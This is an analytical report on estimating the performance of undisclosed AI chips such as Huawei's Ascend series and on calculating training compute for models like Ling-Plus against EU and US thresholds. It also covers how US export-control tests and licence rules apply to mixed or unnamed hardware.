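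Findings about one product may not apply to another. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded from the same model of phone chip that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because too many of the larger dies would be defective. Yet Epoch AI believes that Huawei makes the Ascend 950 with that process. Huawei may be accepting a high rate of defects, or the phone chip may have been a poor basis for predicting how larger chips would turn out.

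### Upper bounds from area, clock speed and power

A chip's peak rate is its number of arithmetic units times the operations each unit performs per clock cycle times the clock speed. A die photograph helps analysts count the arithmetic units but doesn't show the clock speed. Analysts can still estimate the chip's maximum performance from its silicon. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) approximates a chip's computing power as its transistor density times its area. The manufacturing process largely determines the density, and the equipment limits a single die to about 850 mm².

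The easiest method is to scale up from a known chip, but the result can be too low to serve as an upper limit. The original Ascend 910 performs 256 TFLOPS on 456 mm², or 0.56 TFLOPS per mm². At the same density, the 910B's larger die would reach 373 TFLOPS. Scaling by the number of cores instead, at 8 TFLOPS per core, gives 200 TFLOPS for the 910B's 25 cores. That is too low, because *Ascend to Science* (2026) measured 259 TFLOPS on a 910B. Huawei evidently gave the newer cores more arithmetic units, a faster clock or both. Even the estimate of 373 is below two of the published peaks.

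Designs also differ in how much compute they fit into a given area. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) compares two designs on the same manufacturing process, and one has 42% more compute per mm² than the other. A cautious analyst would therefore base an estimate on the densest known design on an equal or better process, then add a margin.

Power also limits the throughput a chip can sustain. The H200 has a dense FP16 peak of 989 TFLOPS and a maximum power draw of 700 watts, or 1.41 TFLOPS per watt. The third-party estimate of the 910B's power draw is 400 watts, so it could sustain about 565 TFLOPS if it were as efficient as the H200. It is almost certainly less efficient, because the H200 is made with a more advanced process. This bound is loose, but an inspector needs only a power meter and a well-documented chip for comparison to calculate it for an unnamed chip.

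### Testing a physical sample

An official who has a working sample can measure the chip's performance. The first test should be matrix multiplication, the arithmetic on grids of numbers that makes up most of training. Multiplying two grids of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers takes 2 × 16,384³ operations, or about 8.8 × 10^12, so a chip that finishes in 34 milliseconds runs at 259 TFLOPS. The tester should try several grid sizes and fill the grids with random numbers, so that the chip can't gain speed by skipping zeros.

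The tester should repeat this in every number format. On Huawei's figures, the 950DT's rate slightly less than doubles each time the number of bits is halved. Multiplying the rate in TFLOPS by the number of bits gives 7,775 in FP16, 7,350 in FP8 and 7,131 in FP4. An officer who used the advertised FP4 rate would give the chip a score 8% too low.

Testers need to check the numerical results as well as the speed, because software can emulate a format that the chip lacks. *SGEMM-cube*, for example, describes a way to approximate 32-bit arithmetic on the original Ascend 910, whose matrix units handle only FP16. A test of that software would measure the speed of the emulated arithmetic and could miss the chip's faster FP16 arithmetic.

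To test memory, the tester can fill the chip with a known pattern and read it back to establish the capacity, then measure bandwidth by timing copies of blocks too large for the chip's internal caches. The chip-to-chip test should send data in one direction, then in both directions at once, and finally among all the chips in a server. Makers don't always specify whether their bandwidth figures count one direction or both. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 2 TB/s for the Ascend 950 counts both, because Huawei calls it 2.5 times the 910C's bandwidth, and the 910C manages about 400 GB/s each way, or 800 GB/s in total.

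The last measurement is sustained power. A chip may start fast and slow down as it heats up, so the tester should run the matrix multiplication for at least an hour with an external meter attached. The tester should also record the power limit, which operators can lower on the H200. The tester should repeat all of the measurements on several chips they have chosen, since a single chip may be defective or come from an unusually good batch.

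The tester also has to know what counts as one chip. *Ascend to Science* measured 324 TFLOPS on a 910C and reported this as 85.5% of the matching peak, which implies a peak of 379 TFLOPS. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the chip as a package of two dies with 24 cores each, and 379 is almost exactly the peak given above for a single 24-core 910B. The test probably used only one of the two dies, in which case the whole package is about twice as fast.

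### Why testing and physical analysis belong together

A chip may be able to run faster than its measured speed, because the software used in the test may be poor. *Ascend-SpMM* (2026) reports that new code for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) made up mostly of zeros ran 13 to 21 times as fast, on average, as the best earlier software on the same Ascend hardware. Ordinary matrix multiplication has less room for improvement once a chip reaches 85% of its peak, but a new chip with immature software may start far below that. A maker could also use firmware, the software built into the device, to limit the clock speed or switch off cores, and remove the restriction after the test.

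The choice of test can hide even more of a chip's performance. *Ascend to Science* measured only 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOPS on the same two Ascend chips for tasks limited mainly by memory speed. A seller who wanted a low rating could present such a result as the chip's speed.

Physical analysis tends to overestimate a chip's performance, because it may count circuits that are defective or switched off and assume clock speeds that the chip can't sustain. The true figure should therefore lie between the measured speed and a properly calculated ceiling.

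For the 910B in FP16, the range runs from the measured 259 TFLOPS to the power-based ceiling of 565. This narrowly excludes the 256 used by Meng and colleagues but leaves the other published figures possible. The chip would be covered by a rule that applied above 200 TFLOPS but not by one that applied above 600. A limit of 350 falls within the range, so the official would need better evidence or a legal presumption about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

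A published training speed can sometimes give a lower bound on a chip's peak performance without a sample of the chip. H2 reports that its Chip C processed 46.2 tokens per second when training a 100-billion-parameter model. At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, that is about 28 TFLOPS, so the chip's true peak must lie between 28 and 156 TFLOPS.

### Independent testing under US export rules

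The United States made laboratory testing a condition for some chip exports in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) permits case-by-case licences to sell H200-class chips to China. An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States, though the laboratory may choose a representative sample to test.

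The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It has to confirm four figures from the licence application: total processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip. The rule defines interconnect bandwidth as the total in both directions, which removes one common ambiguity. Exporters must also declare peak power consumption, but the rule doesn't require the laboratory to confirm it. The rule doesn't set a sample size or test method.

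The laboratory must certify that the chip's capabilities are "at or below" the declared figures. A speed test alone can't establish that, because it gives only a lower bound on what the chip can do. This may not matter much for the H200, which has a public datasheet and many customers who would probably have noticed unexpected speed. The rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States. It also requires exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications since launch, which could expose a version with a temporary restriction.

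An unfamiliar chip would need physical analysis as well. The rule provides no way to examine a Huawei chip in a Shanghai data centre, but a government might be able to obtain one elsewhere. TechInsights (2025) acquired a 910C and released its initial analyses to paying subscribers.

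## Adding up a training run against a legal threshold

To apply a training-compute threshold, a regulator needs to know the total number of operations used to train a model. The regulator can estimate this total from the hardware or, when the chips are unnamed, from the model's size and training data.

### The thresholds in force

The EU has two main thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The figure is indicative, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the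 Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples were research projects by non-commercial groups, which it thought unrepresentative of the models the law should cover.

The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, must then evaluate the model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can learn this before training starts, because developers allocate their chips in advance.

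The lower threshold covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The higher threshold is cumulative and generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate some training data with other models.

These figures can now lead to penalties. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained powers on 2 August to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. An amending regulation in July postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models.

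American state laws use a higher figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. Both laws follow Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also set a capacity threshold.

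H2's largest configuration, with 2,432 chips, would pass 10^23 FLOP in under a week when training a 100-billion-parameter model on about 30 billion tokens a day. It would take about a year and a half to pass 10^25 and 15 years to reach 10^26.

### Estimating from the model

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute and lets providers use either, or any other method that is accurate enough. The architecture-based approach starts from the model. For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, it gives

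training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, or four.

Ling-Plus is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, count only the parameters that are active for a given token. For Ling-Plus, that gives

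6 × 28.8 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about sixteen times the lower EU threshold and a sixth of the higher one. Counting all 290 billion parameters would give 1.6 × 10^25, which is ten times too high and above the higher threshold. The Commission limits its short formula to dense models, which use every parameter, but a hurried analyst could easily miss that restriction.

The formula also leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention uses more compute per token as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that a detailed calculation raised the estimate only from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.06 × 10^25, since about 95% of the training used texts of moderate length.

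The Commission's test for when attention is negligible is probably a mistake. It compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the text length in tokens, and practically any language model passes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the Commission cites, instead compares the width of the model's layers with a twelfth of the text length. H2's test model has a width of 8,192 and a maximum text length of 4,096 tokens, so it easily passes the paper's test. If it trained on texts of 131,000 tokens, it would fail, and the short formula would noticeably understate the total.

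### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak rate and their utilization. When a run uses several types of chip, the natural method is to do this separately for each type and add the results:

training compute = sum over chip types of (number × seconds × peak rate × utilization)

As a shortcut, the Commission tells providers to average the chips' peak rates, weighting each type by its number of chips, and multiply by a single average utilization. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds them up. This method works well for a run that moves from one type of chip to another, because each period has its own peak rate and can have its own utilization, but badly for a mixed job in which chips with very different utilizations run at the same time.

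H2's published training speeds show how much types of chip can differ. Its model has 100 billion parameters, so each token requires about 6 × 10^11 operations. Multiplying that by the number of tokens each chip processed per second gives its useful operations per second, and dividing the result by the chip's peak rate gives its utilization. The last two columns are calculated from figures by Tang and colleagues, who measured each type of chip in a separate job.

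| Chip | Tokens per second | Peak rate at FP16 (TFLOPS) | Useful arithmetic (TFLOPS) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 136.9 | 182 | 82 | 45% |
| B | 143.7 | 156–312 | 86 | 28–55% |
| C | 46.2 | below 156 | 28 | above 18% |
| D | 99.5 | 468–624 | 60 | 10–13% |

No single assumed utilization fits all four chips. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which is about right for Chip A but would put Chip D's computation at four to five times the actual amount.

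Multiplying a cluster's average peak speed by its average utilization can give the wrong figure, even when utilization has been measured. Suppose that a cluster has equal numbers of Chips A and D, and that each type works as fast as it did alone. Chip D's peak is probably 512 TFLOPS, so the average peak is 347. Chip A's utilization is 45% and Chip D's is 12%, for a simple average of 28%. Multiplying the two averages gives 99 TFLOPS per chip. The true figure is 71, the average of 82 for Chip A and 60 for Chip D, so the estimate is 39% too high.

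The simple average causes the error by giving Chip D's low utilization too little weight. Chip D accounts for nearly three-quarters of the cluster's peak capacity, so its utilization should count for nearly three-quarters of the average. With that weighting, average utilization is 20% and the answer is correct. The Commission doesn't specify how to average utilization. A provider that can weight it properly already has the figures for each chip type and could add them up instead.

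Utilization also depends on how the developer runs the job. When Tang and colleagues trained on all four chip types at once, the larger batch gave 35% more throughput than the smaller one on the same 1,024 chips. By the same calculation as before, the useful arithmetic rose from about 51,000 to 68,000 TFLOPS. An analyst who measured utilization during a small-batch test would have underestimated the compute used in a large-batch run by a quarter.

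### Repeated calculations and number formats

The Commission excludes activation recomputation from the legal total, which therefore counts only model operations, the ones that training mathematically requires. The number of hardware operations, meaning those the chips execute, can be considerably higher.

H2's Chip B had to recompute when used alone. If it repeated the entire forward pass, it performed eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and so executed about 115 TFLOPS, of which only 86 count. A regulator who added up readings from a counter inside the chip would overstate its contribution by a third. In a mixed job, some chip types may recompute while others don't, so the regulator also has to make this correction separately for each type.

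The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, but the peak rate and utilization used to estimate the total must refer to the same number format. If a chip's FP8 peak is twice its FP16 peak, multiplying the FP8 peak by a utilization measured against the FP16 peak gives twice the correct count.

A mixed cluster makes this mistake more likely because its chips may not support the same formats. According to *Every FLOP Counts*, only two of Ant's five devices support FP8. When several formats are in use at once and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the shortest format, though they accept that this may overestimate the total. If only some of a cluster's chips can run that format, the regulator would at least have to know which ones.

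The rules for whole-number (integer) arithmetic are less settled. California's law explicitly covers integer operations, but the AI Act's threshold refers to floating-point operations, and the Commission's rule about precision doesn't clearly extend to integers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 in the extreme case of BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with very simple operations. However, they base this figure on the energy BitNet saves rather than the number of operations it avoids, and the figure fits poorly with their own advice to count all operations equally.

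### Ling-Plus from its costs

Ant's price list can be used to calculate the utilization of its unnamed chips. Each trillion tokens required about 1.73 × 10^23 model operations. Ant estimated the cost at 6.35 million yuan with Device D, which pays for about 231,000 device-hours at 27.5 yuan an hour. At Device D's peak rate of 989 TFLOPS, those hours could have produced 8.2 × 10^23 operations, so utilization was about 21%.

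The same calculation is possible for the cheaper system, which cost 5.08 million yuan, but Ant didn't specify its hardware. The result depends on which device one assumes:

| Device assumed | Peak rate (TFLOPS) | Yuan per hour | Device-hours per trillion tokens | Inferred utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, at 6.35 million yuan | 989 | 27.50 | 231,000 | 21% |
| A, at 5.08 million yuan | 370 | 7.00 | 726,000 | 18% |
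| B, at 5.08 million yuan | 120 | 4.50 | 1,129,000 | 35% |
| C, at 5.08 million yuan | 312 | 10.00 | 508,000 | 30% |
| E, at 5.08 million yuan | 147 | 5.64 | 901,000 | 36% |

These utilizations are calculated, and Ant may have measured different values. Its costs are estimates, and the hours may include restarts or idle time. The price list doesn't give a number format for the peak speeds, but it is probably FP16 throughout, because the peaks of Devices C and D match the dense FP16 rates of Nvidia's A100 and H100.

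A hardware-based estimate would depend heavily on the missing utilization rate. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as typical for large language models. An analyst who knew only that Ant had paid for Device D and applied that range would get anything from 1.5 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole run. The architecture-based figure of 1.6 × 10^24 is near the bottom of that range. The Commission's assumed 50% would give 3.7 × 10^24, more than twice the architecture-based figure.

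The costs are more useful for setting an upper limit. Even at 100% utilization, the money spent on 9 trillion tokens would have bought 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Device D or 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP on Device A, which offers the most computing power for the money. If Ant's token count, costs, hourly prices and peak rates are roughly right, pre-training can't have reached 10^25 FLOP, whichever of the five devices Ant used. This check doesn't use the parameter count, but it does depend on the token count, because Ant gives its costs per trillion tokens.

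### Which method suits undisclosed hardware

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use the hardware-based approach as their main one. They argue that it is simple, works for any training technique, and spares developers from disclosing their model designs and dataset sizes, which they guard closely. Cloud companies and other outsiders could also help check it.

This advice assumes that the regulator can look up a chip's peak rate on a datasheet. Nobody can do that for H2 and Ling-Plus, because their chips are unnamed. The developers' preferences are also the reverse of what the study assumes. Ant published its parameter and token counts but kept its hardware secret. The architecture-based approach is more accurate and less intrusive for such a developer. The study's advice makes more sense for an American company that keeps its model's design secret but trains on well-documented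 chips.

Using both approaches is better still. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They want providers to report both, partly because a large gap could reveal a mistake or an omission. The Commission didn't adopt this proposal and accepts a single estimate.

The study also proposes combining the two estimates into one, but the main text uses the geometric mean and the annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. Suppose a provider's estimates are 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. The geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just under it. The difference would rarely matter, but a rule would have to specify which mean to use.

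For a mixed job, the architecture can also help divide the total between the types of chip. In a pipeline, each type's share of the operations is roughly its share of the layers, so chips that run 15 of 32 equal layers do about 47% of the work. A regulator can use that figure and the chips' peak rate to calculate each type's utilization in the mixed job, which may be quite different from its utilization when it runs alone.

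### Where the token count falls short

The architecture-based approach requires trusting the developer's counts of parameters and training tokens instead of the hardware figures. The parameter count is fairly easy to check once a model has been released openly, as Ling-Plus was, but the token count is much harder to check because the finished model doesn't contain a record of it.

Dataset size is a poor substitute for the number of tokens processed in training, since developers can use the same data repeatedly. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained 164 times over on 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion. Using the dataset size would underestimate that model's training compute by a factor of 164. Ling-Plus is simpler, since Ant describes a corpus of about 9 trillion tokens and a pre-training run of the same length.

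Reinforcement learning causes a bigger problem, because the developer may train on only a few of the attempts the model generates. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training on it. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on the best one. For each token of the chosen attempt, generation takes 20 operations per active parameter and training takes 6. The total of 26 is more than four times what the formula gives for the tokens used in training.

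The gap can be much wider. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took 10^11. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. They would count all of it, because the games depended on the model's abilities at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model.

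This mattered little when pre-training accounted for almost all of a language model's compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model, released in January 2025, on later stages of training. They say they have little insight into how other companies do this. The hardware-based approach does count these operations if the developer owns the chips, but it needs a separate utilization figure for them, because generating text usually keeps a chip's arithmetic units less busy than training does.

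For the cumulative threshold, the Commission counts the operations used to generate synthetic training data, which is data produced by other models, unless that data is publicly accessible. The count includes discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the operations used to generate all 100. It need not count the operations used to train the model that generated them.

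Generating synthetic data can be the largest part of the total. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Generation takes 8 × 10^23 operations and training takes only 1.8 × 10^23. If the developer publishes the data, the operations used to generate it no longer count toward the threshold, although the trained model is the same. The Commission excludes them because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data from other public data.

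Erben and colleagues would go further and leave out all synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they concede that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They also point out that neither method solves the problem of a developer who rents the other model through a company's online service and may not know that model's size or the chips it runs on.

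### Runs split between companies

A cumulative threshold applies to the model, so the developer has to add up its training wherever it took place. Suppose a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is divided equally among five cloud companies. Each company sees 4 × 10^24, well below the EU's higher threshold, and only the developer sees the total. The architecture-based approach is easy to use here if the developer keeps an honest count of tokens, because it doesn't matter where each token was processed. The hardware-based approach needs complete figures from all five companies, and leaving one out lowers the result by a fifth.

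If a developer trains several models separately and combines their parameters, the Commission counts the compute used to produce all of those parameters, so ten models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each add up to 2 × 10^25. When a developer builds a mixture of experts out of existing models, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, or 2 × 10^24 in this example. They recognise that a developer could use this to hide compute, but they had found no evidence of anyone doing so.

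Different rules apply when a company further trains another company's finished model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the second company normally becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Ling-Plus would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the original model poses systemic risk and the second company can't be expected to know or estimate the compute used to train it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. When a developer hides its training compute, later companies are therefore left with a default threshold that may be far from a third of the compute actually used.

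### The margin of error and the records

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This leaves a fairly wide range of uncertainty near the threshold. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 10^25, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used slightly less than 10^25. The averaging error in the example with Chips A and D would just fit within the margin because, although the estimate was 39% above the true figure, the error was 28% of the estimate.

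The margin of error doesn't matter for Ling-Plus, because its training compute would have to be six times the estimate to reach the higher threshold. Regulators would do better to focus on runs estimated to be within about a factor of two of a threshold, where a mistake about utilization could change which side of it the run falls on.

A provider that crosses the higher threshold must report the amount of compute to two significant figures and describe how it reached the estimate, including any approximations. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. It does not specifically ask for the makes of the chips or separate figures for each type. A provider with a mixed cluster could apparently comply by reporting one total and explaining how it averaged across chips.

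Erben and colleagues suggest more detailed records: the cluster's specifications for each phase of training, the measured utilization, the duration, and the model's total and active parameter counts. They would accept averages for the whole cluster instead of logs from every chip, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour and individual logs would be unwieldy. For a mixed cluster, averages would be useful only if the developer kept separate ones for each type of chip, along with the number format, whether recomputation was on, and the tokens processed in each period.

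## Applying export controls to mixed hardware

US export controls score one chip at a time, so an export officer can classify each type of chip in a mixed cluster separately, without estimating training compute. But the buyer intends to use the chips together, and the score doesn't reflect that.

### The test for a single chip

The current test is in entry 3A090 of the US control list. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* gives the text as of August 2026. A new rule took effect in November, but it left the technical parameters for chips unchanged, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

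The first measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate calculations, in trillions per second. Each calculation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets count that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the advertised TFLOPS or TOPS. Multiplying this by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely by working with shorter numbers. A chip with 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits scores 4,800, and so does one with 600 TOPS at 8 bits.

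The officer uses dense rates, adds them up across all the processing units on the chip, and takes the highest score from any number format, including integer formats. The entry assumes that the peak is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its published material, which is of little use for a chip whose manufacturer has published nothing.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern processes use. The two measures define two categories of controlled chip:

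| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Exporters need a licence to send chips in either category to China. But a chip with a TPP below 4,800 is outside both categories if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

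The table leaves little room for uncontrolled data-centre chips. Even on the largest possible die, about 850 mm², a TPP of 2,400 gives a density of 2.8, which is enough for category b. A single-die data-centre chip can therefore avoid control only if its TPP is below 2,400, and if its TPP is above 1,600, it also needs a large enough die.

### Classifying Ling-Plus's five devices

*Every FLOP Counts* gives a peak rate for each of the five unnamed devices that Ant Group used for Ling-Plus, but no die areas. If the listed peaks are dense 16-bit figures, as they probably are, multiplying them by 16 gives the following:

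| Device | Peak rate (TFLOPS) | TPP | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 5,920 | 3A090.a |
| B | 120 | 1,920 | a up to 324 mm²; b from there to 600 mm²; neither above |
| C | 312 | 4,992 | 3A090.a |
| D | 989 | 15,824 | 3A090.a |
| E | 147 | 2,352 | a up to 397 mm²; b from there to 735 mm²; neither above |

Devices A, C and D exceed the 4,800 threshold on speed alone. To classify Devices B and E, the officer would need to know their die areas and whether their makers sold them for data centres.

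This exercise shows what data the test needs. It is not evidence that anyone exported these chips to China, let alone illegally. Some may be Chinese designs, and Ant may have bought others before the current limits applied.

The three positive results are also more secure than the two open ones. A chip's 16-bit rate sets a minimum for its TPP, since another format might raise the score but can't lower it. A slightly higher score would change the result for Device E, which supports FP8 and is 2% below 2,400. If its FP8 rate is exactly twice the listed peak, or 294 TFLOPS, its TPP stays at 2,352. At 300 TFLOPS the TPP would be 2,400, and no single die could be large enough to keep the chip out of both categories. Device E's score is about what a maker would aim for when designing the fastest chip the rules allow, although that could be a coincidence.

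Huawei's Ascend 910B shows how much a die measurement can help. Research papers give the peak speed of one version, the 910B3, as either 295 or 313 TFLOPS at 16 bits. These figures give a TPP of 4,720 or 5,008, on either side of the 4,800 threshold. But a die photograph put the area at 666 mm², which makes the density 7.1 on the lower figure, well above the 5.92 threshold. Even the 259 TFLOPS that researchers measured on a 910B gives a density of 6.2. The chip meets the test for category a on any of these figures, as long as the package doesn't contain much other logic. At the measured speed, a total logic area above 700 mm² would bring the density below 5.92.

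### What the law presumes about an unknown chip

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) sets a default for how to treat a chip whose performance is unknown. The rule applies to foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, and to the firms that package and test those chips.

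A foundry knows much about a chip's physical structure but may have to rely on the customer to say what the chip does. This is risky, as TechInsights showed when it found dies made by Taiwan's TSMC inside Huawei's 910C. When a foundry or packaging firm exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, the January 2025 rule presumes that the chip belongs to category a and is meant for data centres. The company must apply for any licence this requires unless it can rebut the presumption.

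The August 2026 text gives three ways to do that. In the first, a designer that the US government has approved, or that qualifies as "authorized", attests to the chip's TPP and performance density. Until the end of 2026, a designer with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries can qualify as authorized if neither it nor its ultimate parent is located in an arms-embargoed country and it agrees to supply information that the foundry passes to the government. After that, the designer must also have applied for approval, and its authorized status lapses 180 days after the application.

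The other two ways depend on the chip's transistor count. If the foundry or an approved packaging firm packages the chip outside the arms-embargoed countries, that company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text has no separate figure for 2028.

The company can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per mm², a 300 mm² die reaches 30 billion. The estimate tends to be high because most designs don't fill every part of the die so densely. If it comes out just above the limit, the company can use the design file for a better estimate. For comparison, the H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari.

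The presumption is a sensible way to regulate undisclosed hardware, because the company that bears the burden of proof can measure the die and identify the process. Transistor count is only a rough substitute for speed, but a foundry can establish it without trusting the designer. The presumption's weakness is that it explicitly excludes everyone except the foundry and the packaging firm. An officer inspecting a reseller's unidentified accelerator cards can't rely on it, and it gives the United States no practical way to make a Chinese foundry report.

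The presumption is still in force. The law firm Holland & Knight reports in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut it and requires a licence worldwide when foundries and packaging firms transfer certain category a chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Designers based outside Taiwan and the listed allied countries can't become authorized at all. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for companies in Israel unless they already have approval.

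American controls can also apply to chips designed and made in China, because they cover some foreign products that depend on US technology. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers the controls, issued guidance on such chips. According to Mondaq, using advanced chips designed or produced by a Chinese company, including Huawei's Ascend series, "risks violating" US export rules. Before using them, a company should confirm with the supplier that all necessary authorizations were in place and still are.

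Under this guidance, a company outside China that adds Ascend chips to its Nvidia servers takes on a legal risk, and identifying the chips publicly makes that risk easier to see. The company therefore has a reason to describe its hardware as vaguely as Ant did. A customer who rents time on unnamed chips can't make the recommended checks until it finds out who made the chips.

The status of the Huawei guidance is less certain than that of the foundry rule. BIS issued the guidance alongside its announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, and formally rescinded that rule in November 2026. The guidance isn't on Holland & Knight's list of the significant changes made that November. The guidance probably still stands, but a company that plans to use Ascend chips would want BIS to confirm that.

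### Licences for China in late 2026

A chip in category a or b needs a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can grant or refuse. BIS used to review applications for China with a presumption of denial. Since January 2026, it has reviewed them case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

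The memory bandwidth limit accounts for performance that TPP doesn't measure. A chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so faster memory can make it more useful even if its arithmetic is no faster. The bandwidth total includes memory inside the chip's package and memory beside it. Memory that the chip reaches through its network links doesn't count if the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth.

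Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is within both limits. Ling-Plus's Device D has nearly the same TPP, but Ant's paper gives its memory capacity and not its bandwidth, so an officer still couldn't tell whether it qualified.

Besides meeting the technical limits, the exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders and have a laboratory review each shipment. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau can't exceed half the TPP the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A maker that had sold a million H200s in the United States could export 500,000.

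If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights (a model's parameters) trained on the licensed chips to undisclosed users without permission. The rule sets no minimum for the share of training done on those chips. When a developer trains a model partly on licensed H200s and partly on Huawei chips, nobody can separate the H200s' contribution to the weights, so the condition presumably covers the whole model. None of these conditions provides a technical check on where the chips are after delivery. A regulator would need something like location verification for that.

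US rules allow a Chinese company to obtain chips far above the 4,800 limit, but very few are arriving. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, each for up to 75,000 H200s, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* noted that Nvidia hadn't delivered any and that the companies had held back after guidance from Beijing. According to Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because China hadn't approved large-scale imports.

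On 17 November Nvidia told analysts that it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the previous quarter, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported. The company gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that the $2.4 billion covers all Hopper chips, so it can't be converted into a number of H200s.

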